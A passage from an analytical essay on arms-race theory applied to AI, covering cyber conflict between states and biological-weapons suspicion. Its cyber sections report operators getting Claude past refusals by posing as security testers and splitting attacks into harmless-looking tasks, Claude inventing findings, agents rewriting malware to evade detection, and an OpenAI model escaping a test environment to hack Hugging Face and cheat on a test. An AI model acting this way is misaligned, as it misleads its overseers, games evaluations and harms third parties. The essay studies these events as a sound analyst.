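With k = 0.5 and a and g still at 1, arms settle at 2 if neither side fears the other's civilian AI. If C is 10 and each side fears one fifth of it, arms settle at 4, although neither state has become more hostile or more easily alarmed. If k is 0.9, the same civilian industry raises the final level from 10 to 28.

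The share s depends on what Jervis called distinguishability. It would be 0 if outsiders could tell civilian AI from military AI perfectly, and 1 if they couldn't tell at all and assumed the worst. With s = 1 and k = 0.5, arms would settle at 12.

In this example the final level is 2 + sC, so even a stable relationship settles at a higher level when the civilian industry grows. Two governments could see each other's military AI grow every year and believe they were in a runaway race, when each was reacting moderately to the other's commercial growth.

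### How the offense-defense balance affects the reaction

Jervis's other condition, the offense-defense balance, helps determine k and l. He asked how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, a state that sees its rival spend a dollar adds 50 cents, the rival responds with 25 cents, and the build-up levels off at a combined two dollars. If it takes $1.50, each response is larger than the one before. Jervis concluded that when defense has the advantage, states with reasonable ideas of how much security they need can probably avoid an arms race.

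He considered separately whether striking first gives an advantage. This advantage affects the risk of war in a crisis more than the pace of a build-up, because a state that expects to lose its forces in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attack has an intermediate advantage, not when it has the greatest one. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defense is strong, modest forces keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and small. In between, states need large forces to deter each other, and the wars they do fight are large. If this is right, a technology that gradually helps defenders could leave states worse off at first and better off later.

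Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance in cyberspace favors attack or defense. People use "balance" to mean the relative cost of attack and defense, the damage attacks do, how difficult they are, or how tempted states are to launch them, and these don't always go together. Lohn argues that, whatever the answer, the aim should be to push the balance further towards defense.

### When both sides invest more

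In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. This challenges many definitions of the balance, which assume that it stays the same if both sides double their spending.

Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each point has room for at most one division from each side, and an attacker must outnumber the defenders by more than two to one to break through. If each side has two divisions, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts a fifth of a division at each point. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses 0.4 divisions at each, and gets a total of 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, the defender can put half a division at each point, and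 no attackers get through.

The same thing happens with software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a program has N flaws, that attacker and defender search for them independently, and that the attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a program with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker is left with 9. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9. Tools that find flaws automatically would therefore favor attackers up to a point and defenders after it. They would help defenders sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

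This optimistic conclusion depends on defenders finding enough of the flaws, and on programmers not adding new ones faster than defenders find them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many organizations may not invest in defense. In the example above, an attacker who finds 90 flaws while the defender finds 10 is left with 81. The gap between an intelligence agency and a small-town water company could easily be that large.

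*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which the balance can shift toward the attacker. Defensive AI may begin with an advantage, but attackers can erode it with their own AI. The more a defender has invested, the more there is to erode, so each additional unit of offensive AI becomes more valuable relative to a unit of defensive AI. The two models differ in what they assume defensive AI does. A patched flaw stays patched however good the attacker's tools become, but a better attacking AI can evade an AI system that monitors a network for intruders. Finding and fixing flaws may therefore favor the defender in the long run even if detecting intruders does not.

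Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defense against drone swarms may follow this pattern but that missile defense is unlikely to. For a state deciding how to respond to a rival's AI, the stage of the competition may matter as much as the technology, because matching the rival's investment might make both states less safe in one decade and safer in the next.

### Technology races and safety

Unlike Richardson's equations, which have no end point, another family of models describes races to be first with a powerful technology, in which a competitor can go faster by taking less care. In a simple version, each competitor's speed is its capability minus the effort it puts into safety. Suppose the leader's capability is 10, and a rival with a capability of 9.5 puts no effort into safety. The leader stays ahead only if it keeps its own safety effort below 0.5. If the rival's capability were 7, the leader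 could put almost 3 into safety and still stay ahead.

This is one reason to think closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, as Hatz reports that a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues concluded. The model combines the security dilemma with features of patent races. It also suggests that safety work can backfire by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if a state deploys it now and a 2 percent chance if it waits a year. The state waits. Then researchers find a way to cut the immediate risk to 4 percent, which the state considers acceptable in a race. It now deploys at once, which raises the chance of disaster from 2 to 4 percent.

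A race can also become more dangerous as the competitors learn more about each other's capabilities. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team that learns it is just behind can tell whether a shortcut would win it the race, which it couldn't do without knowing where it stood.

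This seems to contradict Rathjens, who wanted the superpowers to know more about each other so that they would stop overreacting, but the two arguments concern different situations. Accurate information calms a state that overestimates its rival, and it may allow a leader with a long lead to slow down. In a close race with a large prize, however, it confirms to each state that shortcuts could decide who wins. Before recommending more openness about AI, one would want to know whether governments are exaggerating each other's progress or are in fact close.

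### Wohlstetter's objection

*Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (Wohlstetter, 1974) showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen, whereas the theory of a spiral predicts that spending will rise. In 1974 dollars, the strategic budget exceeded $19 billion in its three peak years between 1956 and 1961, and was $6.77 billion in 1974. From 1961 it fell by about 8 percent a year on average. The arsenal's total explosive power had once been two and a half times its 1972 level.

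Wohlstetter thought others had missed the decline because they noticed new weapons and overlooked the retirement of old ones. The United States had scrapped nearly 1,500 medium bombers of a single family, along with several types of missile it had introduced only a few years earlier. The number of offensive warheads did grow by about half between the end of the 1950s and 1972, though the average warhead became much less powerful.

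He also described cases in which perceiving a greater threat could lead a state to respond less. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on defending North America from bombers, partly because planners underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have intercontinental missiles. A more accurate forecast, though more frightening, might have persuaded them not to build those defenses.

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 that the two superpowers were like "apes on a treadmill", copying each other and getting nowhere. His grandson recounts the exchange in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). The elder Warnke cited the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union moved to deploy missile defenses. The United States responded with its own defenses and with missiles that carried several warheads each, which could overwhelm the Soviet system. The Soviet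 Union then began to take similar steps.

Both men could be right, because a state can react strongly to a rival even while its budget falls. In Richardson's stable case, with k = 0.5 and a final level of 2, if one state starts with 3 units of arms and the other with 1, the first state's arms fall and the second's rise until both reach 2. This resembles what Wohlstetter saw, as the Soviet Union caught up with an American arsenal that was shrinking by several measures. His figures are still strong evidence against a runaway spiral in American strategic spending.

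### The statistical record and domestic politics

Since Richardson, researchers have fitted his equations to many pairs of rivals. According to Smith, most surveys of this work find limited evidence of a stable relationship between the two sides' military spending or capabilities. India and Pakistan looked like a good example of such a relationship from 1962 to 1997, but it then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

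A poor fit may result from the data. Researchers have to choose between budgets and numbers of weapons, pick an exchange rate, and decide how long a reaction should take, and the results are sensitive to these choices. Smith warns that researchers can also use this freedom to keep trying versions until one confirms what they already believed. The coefficients are ambiguous too. A large value of *a* could mean that a country is tired of paying for weapons, that it quickly reaches the level it wants, or that its bureaucracy is slow to change.

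A good fit wouldn't show that two countries are reacting to each other either, because their spending can rise together when each has an arms industry that lobbies for larger budgets, or when both fear a third country. Some scholars think such causes are the main ones. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that each country's weapons policy followed its own internal imperatives. Nils Petter Gleditsch's list of explanations includes interest groups, authoritarian rule, relations with allies and the pull of new technology, as well as reactions to a rival.

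Congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the Defense Department's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, never with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter agreed that bureaucracies mattered, citing a 1957 study by a Navy analysis group that concluded nuclear missiles would make ships and soldiers more important. But he doubted that rivalry between services could explain a spiral, because other departments compete for the same money, some officials make their careers by cutting budgets, and large organizations are better known for resisting new ideas than for embracing them.

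Domestic explanations of why states adopt a technology are stronger for AI than they were for missiles, because governments also want AI for their economies. As with missiles, companies that want to sell to an army and officials who want bigger budgets both have a reason to describe a foreign threat.

Countermeasures are better evidence than budgets that a state is responding to a rival. An army might buy a model to translate documents regardless of what its rivals do, but a navy needs decoys that fool a sonar model only if somebody has such a model or may soon get one. The multiple warheads that Warnke cited are evidence of this kind, though not conclusive, since a missile with several warheads can also hit more targets. For AI, the strongest evidence comes from cases in which one state adopts a system, a rival takes a step that makes sense only as a response, and the first state then has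 to change the system.

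## How is AI used in hacking between states, and does constant contact settle down?

Hackers who work for states have long been in an action-reaction cycle with network defenders. The hackers write tools, defenders learn to recognize and block them, and the hackers write new ones. People used to do nearly all of this work, but in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its model Claude had done most of the attackers' work.

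### State hackers who use commercial AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and warning victims.

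Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved each escalation and decided what data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a stage that required two to ten minutes of its operator's time. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour stage could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once.

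Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defenses. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers lost time checking its results. The 80 to 90 percent figure also measures only the amount of work the model did, so it may understate the contribution of a person who picks the right target and knows when to stop.

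Kraprayoon and Ee, in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, point out that the group risked exposure by using Anthropic's product. The group apparently thought the labor saved was worth the risk, or expected no serious penalty.

Other companies have found similar activity. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites Google's reports that state-sponsored users from China, Iran and North Korea misused its Gemini assistant, and that a Russian government-backed group attacked Ukrainian targets with a tool that queried an open-weight model. A ban by one company offers limited protection because hackers can switch to another company's model or run one themselves.

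By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the methods of the Chinese campaign spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. As Otto (2026) summarizes the change in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, state hackers have lost the skill advantage that once set them apart. Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

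Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that automated its responses to defenders. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers whom the American and British governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its software and, if they did, rewrote the software until it was no longer detected.

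Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognize an attackers' tool, because the attackers had to pay people to build a new one. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can develop them. The group's targets included ministries and drone manufacturers. It stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, so it used AI partly to learn about an opponent's AI.

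### The American strategy and the NSA's use of Mythos

The White House released President Trump's cyber strategy on March 6, 2026. It pledges to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand both network defense and the disruption of opponents, according to Cyber Daily. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out many steps by themselves. The government will also create incentives for private firms to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026).

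The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that all six pillars of the strategy mirror earlier government policies. Csernatoni and Pawlak nevertheless see a more aggressive posture, with offensive operations becoming a routine tool of statecraft. They worry that contractors may be among the first to deploy offensive AI agents, which would make it harder to tell whether a state was responsible for an attack.

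The strategy looks partly like a reaction to China. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that disclosures of Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications and other critical systems largely drove the tougher approach. Those intrusions explain why Washington wants to retaliate, but they don't show that Chinese use of AI caused the pledge on agentic AI. The US government was already buying AI for its offices and would probably have wanted it for its hackers too.

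The clearest American example is the NSA's use of Mythos. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, calls this use "experimental" and says the agency has searched Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks for weaknesses.

The Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) presented this as offensive use. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, cautioned that it was unclear whether the agency was actively using Mythos in hacking operations. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the NSA has used Mythos to look for ways into foreign networks, but does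 not establish that it has used Mythos to break into one.

The agency's access has not been secure either. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some NSA staff lost access too. The government lifted the ban on foreign nationals two weeks later. Csernatoni and Pawlak see the episode as a reason for Europe to depend less on American models. An ally, much like a rival, may thus respond to a state's control over AI by building its own models.

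The AI Security Institute's tests give some idea of what the NSA might gain. Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking challenges 73 percent of the time and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. Long attacks require high reliability at each step. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and can't retry would complete all 32 steps in only 3 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would complete them in 72 percent. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. However, no one was defending the simulated network, and Mythos struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

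### Cyber persistence theory

*Cyber Persistence Theory*, a 2022 book by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, offers a theory of why states hack each other all the time and argues that this can make them safer. It starts from the premise that networks connect rivals directly, with no border or distance between them. Each state's cyber forces can reach the other's computers at any moment, so they are in constant contact.

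New weaknesses keep appearing in computer networks, and someone can always exploit them, so a state can't protect itself there just by threatening retaliation, as a nuclear power can, or by holding territory, as an army can. If it waits for an attack, it leaves the initiative to its rivals. The theory therefore calls for continuous operations to find and exploit weaknesses before a rival does. This can mean breaking into a rival's server or fixing the state's own flaws before the rival uses them. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, adopted the approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

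The claim about stability draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that opponents can settle on limits without discussing them. In the Korean War, for example, American aircraft largely stayed out of China, and Communist aircraft left American bases in Japan alone, though no agreement required either. Fischerkeller and Harknett think hackers can reach similar understandings through what they call agreed competition.

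Suppose one state copies files from another's foreign ministry, and the other does the same in return. The first then disables a hospital's network and gets a much harsher response. After enough exchanges, both know roughly what the other will tolerate. On this view, a state that holds back doesn't help its rival learn where the limits are. Repeated contact should make both states' behavior more predictable, as long as both want to advance their interests without starting a war.

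Britain led a sustained campaign that worked against LockBit, a criminal gang that encrypted victims' files and demanded ransom. The authorities disrupted the gang's systems and publicized what they had done, which damaged trust among its members. Monica Kello and Harknett, who analyze the campaign in MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, argue that linked operations of this kind wear an opponent down more effectively than isolated attacks. However, an intelligence agency with salaried staff may be much harder to wear down than a criminal gang, which depends on trust between people who can leave.

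MacColl and colleagues also ask whether states with fewer resources than the United States can operate so persistently. AI could help them do so, because a few operators with capable agents can do work that once took a large team. But more participants would not necessarily make the competition more stable, since each new state has to learn limits that the others may already understand.

### Healey and Snyder's objection

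Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, think the theory describes recent cyber conflict better than it predicts where the conflict is going. Jason Healey helped set up the first military cyber command in 1998, and Jack Snyder is a political scientist at Columbia University. They accept that disrupting adversaries may be sound practice, but they dispute the claim that it leads to stability.

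Healey and Snyder call a system stable if it corrects disturbances, as a thermostat does, and unstable if a disturbance leads to larger ones. For a rivalry to settle, something has to make further gains not worth pursuing. An empire's costs rise as its armies move farther from home, so it eventually stops expanding. States caught in a security dilemma can stop when defending is easier than attacking. Healey and Snyder find no comparable limit in cyberspace, where the main rivals are all used to easy gains at little apparent risk.

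Whether constant contact settles down then depends largely on what the rivals want. In what Healey and Snyder call a balanced competition, neither side seeks control of the whole field, and each can decide for itself that escalation isn't worthwhile. In a competition for dominance, each side limits itself for now while trying to shift the balance decisively in its favor. The loser will have to live under the winner's rules, so both will take greater risks before giving in. They need agreed limits more than rivals in a balanced competition do, but it is harder for them to reach an agreement.

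Cyber persistence theory leans towards balanced competition, but Healey and Snyder think political and military leaders now often aim for dominance. The Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber has said the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Healey and Snyder also argue that President Putin needs to destabilize the West to feel secure, and that President Xi believes he needs stolen technology and a credible threat to American infrastructure. Rivals with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what counts as going too far.

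The closest model of learning by retaliation is tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. It won a 1980 tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The programs could see exactly what their opponents had done, which governments often can't. Governments also tend to regard their own operations as acceptable and the other side's as treacherous.

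According to US intelligence agencies, Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he thought the United States was behind the Olympic doping scandal and the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. He saw the interference as retaliation, while Americans responded to it as an unprovoked attack.

Even a small bias of this kind can accumulate. Suppose each side answers an attack with one it considers equally harmful, but the victim always judges an attack a fifth more harmful than the attacker intended. After ten responses, the attacks are more than six times as harmful as the first. If victims judged attacks a fifth less harmful than intended, the attacks would shrink to about a tenth of the original harm. As in Richardson's equations, the outcome depends on whether each response is slightly larger or smaller than what provoked it.

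There is little evidence for the theory that constant contact settles down. Healey and Snyder see no obvious fall in the number or severity of state attacks in the eight years since Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, and they think the consequences are getting worse. Commanders have told Congress about dozens of activities but haven't described a rival backing down. The trend alone doesn't refute the theory, because attacks might have risen even faster without the strategy and some successes may be secret. More attacks would also be consistent with the narrower claim that rivals learn to stay below the threshold of armed conflict.

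But the absence of war is weak evidence for the theory, because great powers have generally avoided direct attacks on each other for decades, both with conventional weapons and in networks. Healey has asked since 2018 how long the strategy should take to work and what would count as failure. Without answers, officials can treat every new attack as a reason for more operations.

One of the steepest drops in hacking that Healey and Snyder identify followed political pressure. In 2013 President Obama's national security adviser said publicly that Chinese theft of intellectual property had become a central issue between the two governments. China later cut such operations drastically, according to senior American officials and the security company FireEye. This is one case involving one kind of espionage, but persistent engagement has no comparable publicly known success against a state.

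### AI makes an opponent's moves harder to interpret

A state can learn a rival's limits from an exchange only if it knows who did what and whether they meant to. AI makes both harder to establish. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of government involvement, but Anthropic says they no longer can, because a lone hacktivist and a state operator have each sustained campaigns that until recently would have needed many skilled people.

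An agent may also do something its operators never intended. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. If an intelligence agency's model had done this to a foreign company, the victim's government would probably have assumed it was deliberate. That government might then have misjudged what the agency considered acceptable, or retaliated for an attack nobody had ordered.

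### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

If AI gave defenders a lasting advantage, it could provide the brake that Healey and Snyder find missing. Kraprayoon and Ee worry that it will do the opposite. They consider AI systems that could carry out an entire operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Chinese intelligence ran an operation of this scale when it stole millions of security clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management over several months.

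Kraprayoon and Ee think the shortage of skilled people limits what states do. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers had used up their prepared tools and turned to cruder attacks. With capable AI agents, an attacker could work through a whole sector, such as banking or energy, without waiting for human operators to be free. Frontier models scored almost zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late that fall. Kraprayoon and Ee don't claim to know how the balance will shift overall, but they expect utilities, hospitals and volunteer software maintainers to struggle most.

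Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, reaches a more hopeful conclusion in a 2026 article in the journal International Security. He argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. Important targets are well defended, so attackers need creativity and deception, and he considers AI weak at both. Defenders mainly need to spot unusual patterns quickly in large amounts of data, which AI does well. The best-defended organizations also have the most data to train it on.

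Maschmeyer uses the Hugging Face incident as an example. The OpenAI model took 17,600 actions within four days, far more than a human team could. But this activity exposed it, and Hugging Face caught it with help from its own AI agents. He thinks attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. A state can slow its agents down and supervise them closely, but it then loses much of the benefit of automating.

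He expects attackers to do well in the short term because many organizations will adopt defensive AI slowly. Once most have it, large and capable organizations should become harder to attack than they are now. States might respond by putting all their skill into a few very large operations before defenders learn their methods, which could make those operations less predictable.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The Chinese campaign of 2025 broke into only a handful of its targets, its model produced made-up results, and Anthropic discovered it because of its sustained activity. Mythos also had trouble with a defended network. The Russian group fits less well, because it used AI specifically to avoid detection.

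Detection also helps only if it comes before the damage. In one criminal case that Anthropic describes, intruders went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. These cases are also a biased sample, because the public learns mostly about hackers who get caught, so a state that used AI well and avoided detection would not appear in the evidence.

Maschmeyer's argument depends on AI remaining poor at deception and creativity. Lohn instead considers several levels of AI ability, from current to expert and beyond. He also separates a world in which a few organizations control the best models from one in which anyone can run them. He examines how AI would change nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He finds that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to whether it favors attackers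 or defenders.

Lohn examines two arguments that seem to contradict each other, that attackers need only one success and that they must get through all of a target's defenses. Which matters more depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who tries 1,000 companies with a 1 percent chance at each is almost certain to get into at least one. A spy who wants the plans for one specific submarine, and must pass four layers of defense with a 30 percent chance at each, succeeds less than 1 percent of the time.

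If AI raises the spy's chance of getting through each layer to 50 percent, the spy succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If better defenses lower that chance to 15 percent, the spy succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. The same technology could leave a defense ministry safer while small companies suffer more break-ins. That would fit both Maschmeyer's optimism about large organizations and Kraprayoon and Ee's fears for weak ones.

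### More flaws found than fixed

The number of recorded software flaws doubled in 2026, and Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The article puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4 percent, the same as before, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. Neither figure includes flaws that an intelligence agency exploits without anyone noticing.

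Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix, though some of the others may be recent or minor.

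This gap weakens the hopeful result of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which automated searching eventually favors defenders. In the model, the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 90 of a program's 100 flaws but the defender fixes only 4 percent of those it finds, the attacker is left with about 87 usable flaws instead of 9. Whether AI helps defenders may therefore depend more on how quickly people can test and install repairs than on how well AI finds flaws. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's software are already overloaded. The cURL project, which makes a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because low-quality AI reports overwhelmed its maintainers.

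### The race to patch PHP

When defenders discover a flaw, everyone may have to act quickly. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The discovery therefore disrupted services before any large attack. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but no one had reported mass exploitation, according to SC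 Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

It's hard to know whether the rush to patch prevented a disaster or attackers were less ready than people feared. Either way, the leak gave any state that wanted to exploit the flaws a reason to do so at once, before they were patched.

The fixes also protected websites in every country that installed them, including America's rivals. Any intelligence agency that already knew about the flaws began to lose its access.

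## How does AI in biotechnology feed suspicion between states?

States hack each other every day, but they very rarely use disease as a weapon. Biological research, however, goes on continuously, as companies design drugs and governments study dangerous germs to protect soldiers and civilians from them. AI now speeds up parts of this work. A state that finds an intruder in its network has evidence of a hostile act, but when it worries about a rival's biology, it can usually only look from the outside at a laboratory where people may be making a vaccine or a weapon.

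### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no list of forbidden germs, but prohibits states from keeping any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test of purpose covers germs that nobody had thought of in 1972, including any that an AI model might help design. However, outsiders can't observe a state's purpose, even if they can measure how much of a germ it holds.

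Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research and provided for on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The treaty therefore doesn't forbid research, and it gives no inspector the right to check whether research has become weapons development. On December 7, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded a meeting of member states that they still have no way to verify compliance. He also warned that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. Verification is one of seven areas under negotiation before a review conference in 2027. After their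 August session, the negotiators had five working days left to finish their report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

Defensive biological research requires many of the same materials and experiments as offensive research. Vaccine developers have to grow the germ and infect animals with it. Engineers who test an air sensor have to spray something for it to detect. Testing a vaccine against an altered strain may require making that strain. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet military institute, infected himself with plague and carried it to Moscow, where he and two others died. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls Berlin, who had been working on a vaccine, the first Soviet biological weapons researcher known to have died of a germ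 under study.

Quantity is a better clue, since no vaccine laboratory needs tons of anthrax. But a state can build the capacity to make that much and wait to use it. The Soviet Union later had at least seven or eight plants that could start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Before the order, a visitor would have seen large fermentation tanks, which drug companies also use.

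When the evidence is this ambiguous, two analysts can reason correctly from the same fact and reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of weapons laboratories and 20 percent of purely defensive ones refuse foreign visitors. An analyst who starts out thinking there is a 2 percent chance that a rival's laboratory makes weapons should raise that estimate to about 8 percent after learning that it refuses visitors. An analyst who starts at 50 percent should raise it to about 82 percent.

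A laboratory's use of AI is even weaker evidence of a weapons program than restricted access. If weapons laboratories and vaccine laboratories are equally likely to use AI models, finding a model in a laboratory should not change an analyst's estimate of which kind it is. AI may also weaken other evidence, because a team that tests designs on a computer before growing anything leaves less for satellites or spies to detect. Smithson (2025) examines how visible the covert Soviet and Iraqi programs were, with the aim of improving detection. Both programs were industrial in scale, and the early, computer-based stages of a new program would be harder to see.

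### The Soviet program after 1972

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. The expanded program used genetic engineering to make germs that could survive antibiotics, get past vaccines and escape detection. It eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, an organization that posed as part of the civilian drug industry.

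So when one side gave up these weapons, the other built more. A defender of the action-reaction account could answer that Soviet officials were reacting to an American program they wrongly believed had gone underground, and there is evidence that many did believe this. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who co-wrote a history of the Soviet program, that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed all of them on secret American weapons work. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Like the analyst who starts at 50 percent, the Soviets were already suspicious. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports from a talk by Leitenberg that they were sure the Americans were cheating because they would have done the same.

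From 1965, the FBI and the US Army encouraged the mistake by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a covert offensive program continued. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. Wellerstein points out that a government cannot really withdraw disinformation, because nobody would believe its admission that it had lied.

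Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book said the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes the book more cautiously, saying that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The 2012 and 2014 judgments are compatible, because the deception could have increased anthrax output in a program that would have existed anyway.

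The program also had older, domestic causes. It began in 1928, when no enemy of the Soviet Union had a similar program. By the late 1960s some officers thought it was achieving nothing and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Two men argued for keeping the program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the state had suppressed for decades in favor of Trofim Lysenko's theories. He saw that the armed forces could pay for this work, and supposedly said that the leadership would give nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, wanted to save his program.

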